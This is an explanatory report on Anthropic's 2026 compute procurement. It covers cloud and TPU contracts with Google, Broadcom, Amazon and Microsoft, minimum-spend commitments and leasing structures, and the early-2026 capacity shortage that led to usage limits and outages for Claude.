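# Anthropic's 2026 infrastructure scaling strategy and the hiring of Eric Boyd

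## How an AI company obtains computing capacity

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops Claude, a family of language models. In April 2026, when it was short of computing capacity, it signed its largest computing deal up to then. The next day it hired Eric Boyd, who had run Microsoft's AI platform, as head of infrastructure. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, called the deal part of a "disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure". *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by October Anthropic's commitments for future capacity totaled hundreds of billions of dollars.

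Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before listing on Nasdaq in November 2026, gives that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The company's largest expense is compute, the capacity for training and running AI models, which includes chips, the buildings that house them and electricity. Compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini.

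### What Claude needs compute for

To train a model, a large set of machines works through data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Anthropic divides its computing budget among developing new models, serving customers, and its own employees, who use Claude to speed up their research and product work. Rao described this split in a May 2026 interview, available in transcript as Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

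These parts compete for the same machines. Rao said that Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development, even when that makes customers harder to serve. He also said that the compute employees use could support billions of dollars of revenue if Anthropic sold it instead. So when capacity runs short, customers or staff are affected before the next model is. Customers notice quickly because inference has to happen when somebody asks a question, while a training run can be delayed by a week.

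### Chips, gigawatts and their price

AI models run on accelerators, chips built to multiply very large tables of numbers, which is most of the arithmetic the models do. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Anthropic uses them along with Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Suppliers mount accelerators in racks, and a big data centre holds thousands of racks, along with the network that connects them and the equipment that cools them.

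The industry measures large data centres by the electric power they can draw rather than by their number of chips, since one new accelerator can do the work of several old ones. One gigawatt, or a billion watts, is enough for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which announced the research group's database of data centres tracked through satellite images and building permits. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts that to the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million H100s, an older Nvidia GPU commonly used as a unit of comparison.

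Power figures for computing capacity are not always comparable, because some count only the servers and others count the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI puts the whole-site figure at about 1.3 times the server figure. Announcements often omit which measure was used.

That ambiguity explains part of the spread in estimates of what a gigawatt costs to build. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power. The brokerage Bernstein estimated about $35 billion that autumn, well under the $50 billion to $60 billion that Nvidia had given investors. According to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), Bernstein thought Nvidia had later, more expensive generations of chips in mind. A newer estimate from Foxconn, which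 assembles AI servers, is consistent with that explanation. In June 2026 it put a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation at up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Foxconn assumed 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or some $32 billion for the racks alone. Although Nvidia and Foxconn both sell the equipment they are pricing, $35 billion to $50 billion seems a fair working range for a gigawatt ordered in 2026.

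Epoch AI's model for a typical large American cloud company estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of servers costs about $8.5 billion a year, spread over the life of the equipment. The estimate rises to about $13 billion if the chips last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Electricity is a much smaller part of the cost. The model's inputs imply a power bill of around $0.6 billion a year, and Foxconn's higher figure for its own design is $1.3 billion. An idle gigawatt therefore costs nearly as much as a busy one, and a good part of any compute contract settles who pays for idle capacity.

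### Renting, leasing and owning

The simplest arrangement is to rent from a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which buys the accelerators up front, houses and runs them, and charges the customer. If the customer pays only for the hours it uses, the cloud company also bears the risk that machines will sit idle, though it can offer them to other customers. Customers that reserve very large blocks of capacity usually have to promise a minimum payment, which shifts most of that risk to them.

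Another drawback for Anthropic is that all three suppliers develop their own AI products. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that the suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn about its business from its orders.

An AI company can also lease chips, paying an agreed rent for a whole set of machines over several years. The owner may be a special purpose vehicle, a company created to hold the assets, contracts and debts of a single transaction. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this works for a batch of TPUs. Anthropic promises five years of rent. The vehicle borrows from investors against that promise, buys the racks as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent pays the interest and repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors have a claim on the racks. Broadcom, which helps design the TPU,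 has also provided a backstop, a promise to cover part of any remaining loss.

Investors thus put up the money, but Anthropic bears the risk of idle machines because it owes rent whether or not it uses them. The investors and Broadcom bear the risk that Anthropic cannot pay. If machines sit idle but Anthropic can still pay the rent, the investors lose nothing.

The third form is the lease of a building to house the leased chips. A developer supplies the site, the grid connection and the permits. A project company borrows to build the data centre and collects rent as it hands over finished capacity. Until handover, the developer and its lenders bear the costs, including the cost of delay. After that, the tenant pays for the space even if it has no equipment to put in it. In August 2026, for example, Macquarie (2026) announced a venture called Theseus Infrastructure. Funds run by Macquarie's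 asset management arm own it together with the Singaporean investor GIC, and it will develop data centres with Anthropic as the main tenant.

Data center buildings last longer than the chips inside them, and the contracts for them do too. Anthropic's TPU lease runs for five years, while the initial term at one of the sites meant for its machines is ten years. Some of its power contracts run for 20 years, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). A tenant on those terms is betting that it will want to fill the same halls with new chips two or three times. Anthropic Direct is the company's name for its combination of leased chips and dedicated buildings, which partners operate for it.

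The last way is for the company to own all its computing equipment. It pays the full cost at the start and bears all the risk of machines sitting idle, but it keeps any resale value and can use spare capacity for other work. Epoch AI found that Google and Meta mostly own their compute. Both have other uses for it. About half of Google's machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its GPUs to choose advertisements and posts. Anthropic has no comparable second business and owns very little. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub, which cited the prospectus. At current prices, that would build about one per cent of a gigawatt. At the end of June, Anthropic had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet begun.

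### Minimum commitments

A minimum commitment, also called take-or-pay, is an amount the buyer must pay over a contract even if it uses less. If a customer commits to $10 billion over five years and uses only $7 billion worth of capacity, it still owes the other $3 billion.

Anthropic's contracts with its three main cloud suppliers require minimum spending "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus, as quoted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). With Google and Amazon, Anthropic must make up any shortfall, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. It can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, so it can't leave because demand for Claude falls. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) points out that Anthropic pays only as it receives the capacity. This gives it some protection,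 because if a data centre opens late, the payments for it start late too.

Suppliers insist on minimums because they borrow against them. Nick Robbins of the cloud company CoreWeave said, at a panel that The Information published as sponsored content, that lenders will always finance a build to serve customers with strong credit. Marc Boroditsky of Nebius, a competitor, described a deal in which Meta agreed to buy any GPUs that Nebius could not sell to others, which let Nebius borrow on Meta's credit. Both men's companies sell computing capacity, which gave them a reason to make financing sound easy. But the TPU lease works on the same principle, and investors did put up the money for it.

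A fixed computing bill magnifies the effect of changes in demand on the buyer's profits. When sales grow faster than expected, the new sales run on machines the company had already committed to pay for. According to Zinner, Anthropic's prospectus attributes the fall in compute costs relative to revenue between early 2025 and early 2026 to this effect. When sales fall short, the company still owes the same amount. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) observed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, so the company is more exposed to a shortfall than one whose customers sign multi-year contracts.

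### Why capacity takes so long to arrive

Rao told the same interviewer that nobody can buy a gigawatt and have it delivered the following week, and that Anthropic plans over one to two years. The physical steps account for most of that time. Deloitte found that the scarcest processors and memory chips take up to 13 months to produce. Once a data centre has a roof, Epoch AI allows about 150 more days to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. Because some of this work can overlap, a buyer can expect to order roughly 12 to 18 months before it needs the machines if a powered site already exists.

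Building on undeveloped land takes longer. For the large American sites in its database, Epoch AI measured or projected between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to the first gigawatt of capacity, with Elon Musk's company xAI at the fast end. The research firm SemiAnalysis warns that more than four years can pass between the purchase of land and delivery, and it is suspicious of very quick builds announced by unknown developers. A large enough order adds further delay because it exceeds what existing factories can produce, and Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of a chip plant takes about two years.

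A buyer therefore has to estimate its demand 18 months ahead, and plausible estimates vary widely for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Another 18 months at that rate would multiply demand by about 32, while growth of threefold a year would multiply it by about five. No supplier can build enough capacity at short notice to cover the difference, so a company that guessed too low has to rent existing machines from whoever has them. This short-term compute costs more than capacity under a multi-year contract.

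### Anthropic at the end of 2025

In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would expand its use of Google's cloud to as many as one million TPUs. The deal was worth tens of billions of dollars and was to bring well over a gigawatt online during 2026. Amazon remained Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner. In November Anthropic announced an agreement with Microsoft and a plan to invest $50 billion in American data centres. By the time of the prospectus, its minimum commitment to Microsoft was $44.9 billion. According to an internal OpenAI memo cited by Epoch AI, Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of the year. A competitor's estimate deserves some caution, but if it is right, the October deal alone could nearly double Anthropic's capacity. Epoch AI put Anthropic's run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at about $9 billion, less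 than a fifth of the planned data centre investment.

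## The capacity shortage of early 2026

In early 2026, demand for Claude outgrew the capacity Anthropic had ordered. Run-rate revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion in early April, according to the company's announcement of a new agreement with Google and Broadcom (Anthropic, 2026). The number of business customers each spending more than $1 million a year rose from over 500 in February to over 1,000 less than two months later. When a company grows this fast, its run-rate revenue is much higher than the money it has earned. If the rate had climbed steadily from $9 billion to $30 billion over the quarter, it would have averaged $19.5 billion a year, or about $4.9 billion earned in three months, compared with $7.5 billion for a full quarter at the final rate.

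Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told developers in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth. Fortune (2026) reported that revenue and usage instead grew in the first quarter at a pace that would multiply them 80-fold in a year. Tenfold growth in a year is about 1.8-fold in a quarter, and 80-fold is about threefold. So by the end of March Anthropic faced roughly 70 per cent more demand than it had planned for. This gap is much smaller than the eightfold difference between the annual figures, but Anthropic couldn't close it by placing new orders, which take a year or more to arrive.

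Much of the new demand came from Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic launched in early 2025. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that an influx of consumers followed. Anthropic had insisted that its contract with the US government rule out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Trump administration then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", and many people switched to Claude from ChatGPT and other rivals in support of Anthropic.

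### Why coding agents need so much compute

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and the compute they need rises with the number of tokens. In an ordinary chat, a person asks a question and the model answers. Claude Code is an agent that takes a task and then reads files, runs commands, edits code and checks the result with little or no input from the user. Each action is a tool call, and the model uses its result to determine what to do next.

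The model also needs a record of what it has already done. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the reasons for its edits are available on every later turn. The history grows with each step, and the software sends it to the model again each time.

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, analyzed 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 Claude Code sessions, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. That is about 34 calls per session. If each call added 1,000 tokens to the history, the model would process 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 34,000 at the last, for a total of 595,000, compared with 1,000 for a single 1,000-token chat exchange.

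The real ratio is lower because Anthropic uses prompt caching, which stores text the model has recently processed so that rereading it takes less computation. But even if rereading took no computation, the session would involve 34 times as much new text as the single exchange. Laurenzo was a heavy user, so most customers' sessions were probably shorter.

Subscriptions make this worse for the company selling them, because customers pay the same flat monthly fee however much they use. Lennart Heim, who used to lead compute research at a RAND center on AI and security, discussed the problem in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. He said a heavy user of an office suite costs Google little more than a light one, whereas someone who uses AI ten times as much costs about ten times as much to serve. If ten times as many people each use it ten times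 as heavily, the company needs close to 100 times the compute.

### Tighter limits for subscribers

Claude subscribers have one allowance for each five-hour session and another for the week. Anthropic first rewarded people for using Claude at quieter times. From 13 to 28 March, it doubled the five-hour allowance outside 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). The offer covered the Free, Pro, Max and Team plans but not Enterprise.

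Before the promotion ended, Anthropic also tightened usage limits during busy hours. On 26 March, Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar announced on X that people on Free, Pro and Max plans would use up their five-hour allowance faster during the same weekday window. He estimated that about 7 per cent of users would hit limits they would not have hit before, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. Pro subscribers were the most affected. Only about 2 per cent of Max 20x subscribers, who have a much larger allowance, would notice.

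Weekly limits stayed the same, so Anthropic was trying to move usage to other times of day more than to reduce it. This makes sense if it was short of capacity during American mornings and had spare capacity at night. Anthropic removed the restriction for Claude Code on Pro and Max on 6 May, when it announced a computing deal with SpaceX, according to TokenKarma's *Peak Hours and Usage Limits*. That timing is good evidence that a lack of capacity was the reason for the restriction.

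Anthropic handled the announcement badly. pforret's *Timeline of Claude Session Limits* reports that users noticed the change around 23 March, three days before Shihipar confirmed it, and that some saw their usage meters jump from 52 to 91 per cent within minutes. Others reached a five-hour limit in 20 minutes. TokenKarma noted that Anthropic never put the new peak-hour rule on a support page, so a subscriber who didn't follow its engineers on X was unlikely to find out what had happened.

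### How often the service failed

On 31 March Anthropic (2026) reported on its status page each service's availability over the previous 90 days, almost exactly the first quarter. Other companies' software connects to Claude through the API.

| Service | Uptime over 90 days | Equivalent downtime |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | 98.89% | 24 hours |
| Claude API | 99.04% | 21 hours |
| Claude Code | 99.27% | 16 hours |
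| Claude for Government | 99.88% | under 3 hours |

Established cloud providers typically maintain 99.99 per cent uptime, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026), which summarized Wall Street Journal reporting. That allows about 13 minutes of downtime in 90 days. Anthropic's API was still at around 99.05 per cent in late April, which Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) called substandard for business use. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported only 98.82 per cent for claude.ai.

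The same status page listed 24 incidents that Anthropic resolved between 17 and 31 March. They varied a lot in severity. In one, replies on claude.ai seemed to hang for about five seconds after the text had finished. Two on 17 March affected only free users when Anthropic first identified them. The longest serious failure in that fortnight began overnight on 26 March, Pacific time, when Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the models most customers relied on for demanding work, started returning errors. Error rates took almost seven hours to return to normal.

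Outages did not ease in April. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026), which is based on the status page, lists 49 incidents for the month, with at least one open during 44 of its 720 hours. On 15 April, errors hit claude.ai, the API and Claude Code together. The API recovered within about half an hour, but claude.ai stayed down for longer and Claude Code users who had logged out could not log back in, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code* (2026). Another failure on 28 April lasted 78 minutes and also affected logins, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026).

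Anthropic lost customers because of these failures. David Hsu, founder of the software platform Retool, told the Journal that he preferred Opus 4.6 but had moved to OpenAI because Anthropic's service kept going down.

### Ways to ration capacity

Limits are the most direct way to hold usage down. Heim thought AI companies preferred them to higher prices because everyone still gets some access. Anthropic relied more on limits, but it also stopped some outside tools, including OpenClaw, from drawing on its flat-rate subscriptions. This amounted to a price rise for people who used those tools, since their subscription no longer covered the same work.

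A company can also use less computing power on each answer by sending easy questions to a smaller model, as ChatGPT does in its automatic mode, or by making a smaller model the default. Heim said that Anthropic had started defaulting to Sonnet, which is cheaper to run than Opus and less capable. On 4 March Anthropic also lowered the default "effort" in Claude Code from high to medium, so the model reasoned for less time before acting. Users could change the setting back, but most left it alone.

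Anthropic said it lowered the effort setting because high effort sometimes made Claude think for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said users had complained about how many tokens it consumed. Lower effort also reduced the load on Anthropic's machines, but Anthropic restored the high setting on 7 April, a month before it lifted the peak-hour limits. That timing suggests that saving compute was not the main purpose.

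Researchers usually use the largest share of an AI company's machines. Heim cited reports that research and development took around 60 per cent of compute across such companies. Moving chips from research to customers would ease a shortage quickly but set back the next model. Rao's minimum for model development ruled this out on a large scale. But a source told Axios for *AI's compute wars* that Anthropic scheduled training around peak hours to lower costs. This would also have freed machines when customers needed them most.

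Another option is to drop or delay a product. OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, partly to free compute for coding and business tools. Some observers suspected that Anthropic was also saving compute when it announced Mythos, a larger model, in April without a general release. Anthropic cited security concerns. The suspicion rests mainly on Mythos being expensive to run, and Anthropic's stated reason is enough to explain the decision.

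Anthropic could also rent more machines at short notice, though at a high price. Renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for an hour cost $4.08 in April, 48 per cent more than two months earlier, according to The Decoder.

Competitors took advantage of the rationing. When Anthropic tightened its peak-hour limits, OpenAI said it would double its own, Axios reported. OpenAI's revenue chief also wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough compute. OpenAI is a rival, but Anthropic's limits and Amodei's account of the first quarter support the claim that Anthropic had too little compute. Whether that was a mistake is harder to judge, because Anthropic would have had to commit to the extra capacity before it knew the demand was coming. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* reported Amodei's argument that losing some customers in the short term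 is better than bankrupting the company by overestimating demand.

### Scarce chips or weak engineering

From late February, many programmers also complained that Claude Code had become worse. Laurenzo wrote that it had stopped reading widely before making changes and was making more mistakes. Some users concluded that Anthropic was secretly weakening its models to save compute. Anthropic denied this, and in late April it traced the complaints to three changes in its software, the first of which was the lower effort setting.

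The second was a bug, which Anthropic released on 26 March and fixed on 10 April. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, to reduce processing. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude lost track of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and picked odd tools. The repeated clearing also kept the model from reusing text in the prompt cache, and reprocessing that text wasted compute during the shortage. Anthropic believes this is why some users' limits ran out unexpectedly fast. The bug can't explain the complaints of 23 March, which came before its release.

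The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction telling Claude to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. A later test found a 3 per cent drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

Simon Willison, an independent developer, accepted this account, concluding that the complaints were justified but that the models themselves were not to blame (Willison, 2026). He relied on Anthropic's own investigation, so his conclusion does not independently confirm it. However, Laurenzo found that the decline began in late February, before the first of the three changes. Cherny replied that the analysis had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had stopped displaying Claude's full reasoning but had not reduced it. In early February, Anthropic had also introduced "adaptive thinking", which let the model decide how much to reason, and this may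 account for some of the earlier decline.

The outages that Anthropic explained also had engineering causes. It attributed the long failure of 26 and 27 March to a networking problem that disrupted communication between parts of the system serving its models, according to a copy of its explanation kept by Pingoru (2026). Several other incidents involved logins, which need hardly any accelerator time. Engineering problems also predated the shortage, as Anthropic had published a report on three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025.

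Running these models reliably is also harder than running ordinary software. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, told The Stack that GPUs behave differently from conventional processors and that each model needs a very specific setup on custom hardware. Matan Grinberg, who runs the AI coding company Factory, thought investing more in quickly rerouting requests around errors would help.

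Anthropic ended the March failure by moving work to healthy infrastructure, which is harder to do when most machines are already busy. When it announced a larger deal with Amazon on 20 April, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that rapid consumer growth had hurt reliability and performance for Free, Pro, Max and Team users, especially at peak hours. But the status page gives no cause for most incidents, so it isn't possible to work out how much of the downtime came from a lack of chips. There is a much stronger case that a shortage caused the peak-hour limits than that it caused the outages, some of which would have happened however many chips Anthropic had.

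## The April 2026 agreements with Google, Broadcom and Amazon

On 6 April 2026, while the peak-hour limits were still in force, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of new TPU capacity. It expected the capacity to start coming online in 2027 and planned to put the vast majority of it in the United States, expanding its earlier $50 billion plan for American data centres. Anthropic did not disclose the price or the exact capacity.

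Krishna Rao called the agreement Anthropic's largest compute commitment so far and a continuation of its "disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure". He said the company was building the capacity to serve a customer base that had grown exponentially and to keep Claude at the forefront of AI development.

Anthropic was buying capacity for the demand it expected in 2027 and later, so the agreement could not help the subscribers who were hitting their limits that week. The company still needed another source of capacity for 2026.

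### Google, Broadcom and the 3.5 gigawatts

Google designs TPUs with Broadcom's help, runs them in its own data centres and rents them to customers through its cloud business. Broadcom supplies the chips and much of the equipment that connects them. Anthropic pays Google for the capacity that Google hosts, and it separately leases TPU equipment from Broadcom.

Anthropic was already a Broadcom customer. In September 2025 Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, told investors that an unnamed customer had ordered $10 billion of TPU racks. In December he identified the customer as Anthropic and said it had since ordered another $11 billion. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal yet with Google and Broadcom* (2026), Anthropic was already due to receive one gigawatt of compute during 2026. Analysts at Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would earn $21 billion in AI revenue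 from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027.

Many reports gave the size of the April deal as 3.5 gigawatts, a figure that came from Broadcom. On the day of the announcement, Broadcom filed a Form 8-K, which listed American companies use to report important events to investors. Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) first describes its contracts with Google. Broadcom will develop and supply future generations of TPUs, and provide networking and other components for Google's AI racks until as late as 2031. The filing then says that Anthropic will have access "through Broadcom" to about 3.5 gigawatts, starting in 2027, as part of the multiple gigawatts it had committed to.

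Anthropic put the whole agreement at five gigawatts when it announced its next funding round, in a statement published by its investor GIC. Of that, 3.5 gigawatts would come through Broadcom, and the remaining 1.5 gigawatts would presumably come from Google directly.

Neither Broadcom nor its partners disclosed financial terms, according to Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips* (2026). At $35 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, 3.5 gigawatts would cost roughly $120 billion to $175 billion to build. Owning and running that capacity would cost about $30 billion a year, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion per gigawatt. That equaled Anthropic's entire run-rate revenue at the time. TPUs may be cheaper than the equipment behind those estimates, but even at half the price, Anthropic would have needed much more revenue to afford all of this capacity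 on top of what it already used.

Broadcom wrote in its filing that Anthropic's use of the expanded capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success", and that the companies were still talking to possible operational and financial partners. The wording could mean that Anthropic was free to take less capacity if its growth slowed. Broadcom may also have been warning its shareholders that a young company might not be able to pay for everything it had ordered. The fixed rent in Anthropic's TPU lease makes the second reading more plausible.

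### Amazon's agreement of 20 April

Two weeks later, Anthropic announced that it would spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in return for up to five gigawatts of capacity. The agreement covers Amazon's Trainium2 through Trainium4 accelerators, with an option to buy later generations. It also covers Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, and Amazon said Anthropic would use tens of millions of Graviton cores.

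This agreement did address the 2026 shortage. Anthropic expected a significant amount of Trainium2 capacity in the second quarter and Trainium3 capacity later in the year, totalling nearly one gigawatt by the end of December. If OpenAI's estimate that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 was right, that would increase Anthropic's capacity by up to 70 per cent. Some of the new capacity was for inference in Asia and Europe, where Anthropic had a growing number of customers.

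It helped that Anthropic already trained and ran Claude on more than a million Trainium2 chips. Many of them were in Project Rainier, a computing cluster that had nearly half a million when Amazon launched it. Anthropic's engineers also talk almost daily with Annapurna Labs, the Amazon unit that develops Trainium, about getting more out of the current chips and designing the next ones. This should make Trainium better suited to Claude over time, and it gives Anthropic a reason to stay with Amazon beyond any contract.

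Anthropic reserved up to five gigawatts, but the $100 billion it promised to spend would not pay for that much capacity over the whole ten years. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion per gigawatt, $10 billion a year covers about 1.2 gigawatts. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, says Amazon's chips cost customers significantly less than the alternatives, but even at half Epoch AI's figure the money would cover only about 2.4 gigawatts. Anthropic would therefore have to spend far more than $100 billion to use all five gigawatts for most of the term.

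### The minimum payments

The April announcements did not explain what Anthropic would owe if it used less capacity than it had planned. Anthropic disclosed this in the autumn, in its prospectus. These are the minimums for its three main cloud suppliers as of the amendment it filed on 2 November:

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
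| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

The total is $276.2 billion, or about $34 billion a year. Sean calculated the averages by spreading each minimum evenly over its term. Actual payments will probably start lower and rise as the suppliers deliver more capacity.

Amazon's minimum is close to the figure announced in April. Microsoft's is about 50% more than the $30 billion that Anthropic committed to in November 2025, a figure listed in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic and Google signed their contract in March 2026 and amended it several times up to October. Google's minimum was $114.5 billion in the first version of Anthropic's IPO prospectus, on 26 October, and $6.8 billion higher a week later, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn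 of short-term compute*.

Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU compute from Google and other providers for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion, which is more than Google's entire minimum. The final amount depends on prices, how much capacity the providers deliver, how Anthropic deploys it, and whether certain conditions are met. Anthropic leaves the estimate out of its table of contractual commitments. An earlier report put Anthropic's Google Cloud commitment at $200 billion over five years, but Zinner could not establish whether that figure covered the same agreements.

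Amazon's minimum could become expensive if demand fell. Suppose Anthropic uses $11 billion of Amazon's services a year for four years, and then demand for Claude falls and it uses only $5.5 billion a year for the remaining six. It will have used $77 billion in total. Ignoring the contract's adjustments and exceptions, it would owe Amazon another $33 billion to reach the $110 billion minimum. It would then have paid $66 billion for the $33 billion of computing it used in the last six years, doubling its cost per unit while it was earning less from customers.

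Anthropic could reduce the shortfall by moving work to Amazon from suppliers whose contracts are easier to cancel. This is realistic because Claude already runs on several kinds of chip, but it works only while Anthropic needs more compute in total than it must pay for under all the contracts it can't cancel.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, or about $39 billion a year. Short-term compute made up $5.0 billion of that, according to Rijo. The rest came to a little under $20 billion a year, well below the $34 billion average for the three minimums. If Anthropic replaced its short-term compute with capacity from Google, Amazon and Microsoft as they delivered it, its existing workload would meet the minimums. These look affordable on their own, but are less than a third of everything Anthropic has signed for.

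Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. At the end of June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, according to Kahn. That is about 4 per cent of the three supplier minimums. Anthropic has been offering businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending commitments, which would pass some of the risk on to them. It told investors that to meet its own commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

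Microsoft's contract gives Anthropic slightly more freedom than the other two, because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. This may prove useful, since Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. The amendment of 10 November left the cancellation terms in place, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Anthropic is the only buyer in AIStockWire's database with contracts marked as non-cancelable. This does not show that its terms are unusually strict, because the cancellation terms of most of OpenAI's contracts are not public.

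### Suppliers that are also investors and competitors

Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete with Anthropic and also own shares in it. They use Claude and sell access to it through their clouds. More than 100,000 customers run Claude on Amazon's cloud.

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before April 2026. As part of the April agreement, it invested another $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones. By the time of the prospectus, $15 billion of that offer remained. Zinner reported that Amazon will release it in $5 billion installments as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity under their contracts.

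Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in March. Until December 2030, Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions in certain other compute contracts and to targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months. Anthropic says it has always exceeded those targets. If it misses a target, Google can delay payment. The amount available falls by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside the public offering.

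Outsiders cannot tell how demanding these conditions are because Anthropic redacted Google's revenue targets and Amazon's capacity thresholds in the contracts it published (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The sums still available are smaller than those in earlier accounts, probably because both companies had paid in part of the money by the time of the prospectus. In June, *Amazon, Alphabet profit from Anthropic's IPO* (Liyanage, 2026) put the total commitment from Google's parent company, Alphabet, at up to $40 billion.

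Microsoft agreed to a smaller investment of up to $5 billion in November 2025, when Anthropic made its original $30 billion commitment to Microsoft's cloud. Broadcom helps finance Anthropic by accepting notes in place of some of the rent on its chips, though it is not a shareholder of this kind.

By investing in Anthropic, Amazon and Google may be paying for some of their own sales. But even the full investments first reported for 2026, $25 billion from Amazon and $40 billion from Google, would cover less than a quarter of the minimum in Amazon's contract and about a third of the minimum in Google's. Most of the money will have to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

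The conditions on the investments are a bigger weakness. If Anthropic's sales fell, it could miss the revenue targets Google set. It would probably also take on new capacity more slowly, which could delay Amazon's next payment. The minimums would stay the same, so Anthropic could lose access to its suppliers' money when it most needed help paying them.

Amazon's and Google's investments give them little formal control over Anthropic. Amazon can own at most 12 per cent of the company and Google 14.99 per cent, although each can waive its own limit. Both hold a class of shares that generally carries no votes and belongs mainly to what Anthropic's prospectus calls "strategic business partners". Because the prospectus identifies major shareholders and related parties by their voting shares, its sections on them leave out Anthropic's largest business relationships, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026)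 pointed out in *Adding it Up*.

Amazon also has some influence as a lender. It holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic that were supposed to convert into shares, but the conversion would have taken Amazon over its 12 per cent limit. When the loans mature, Amazon can recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements.

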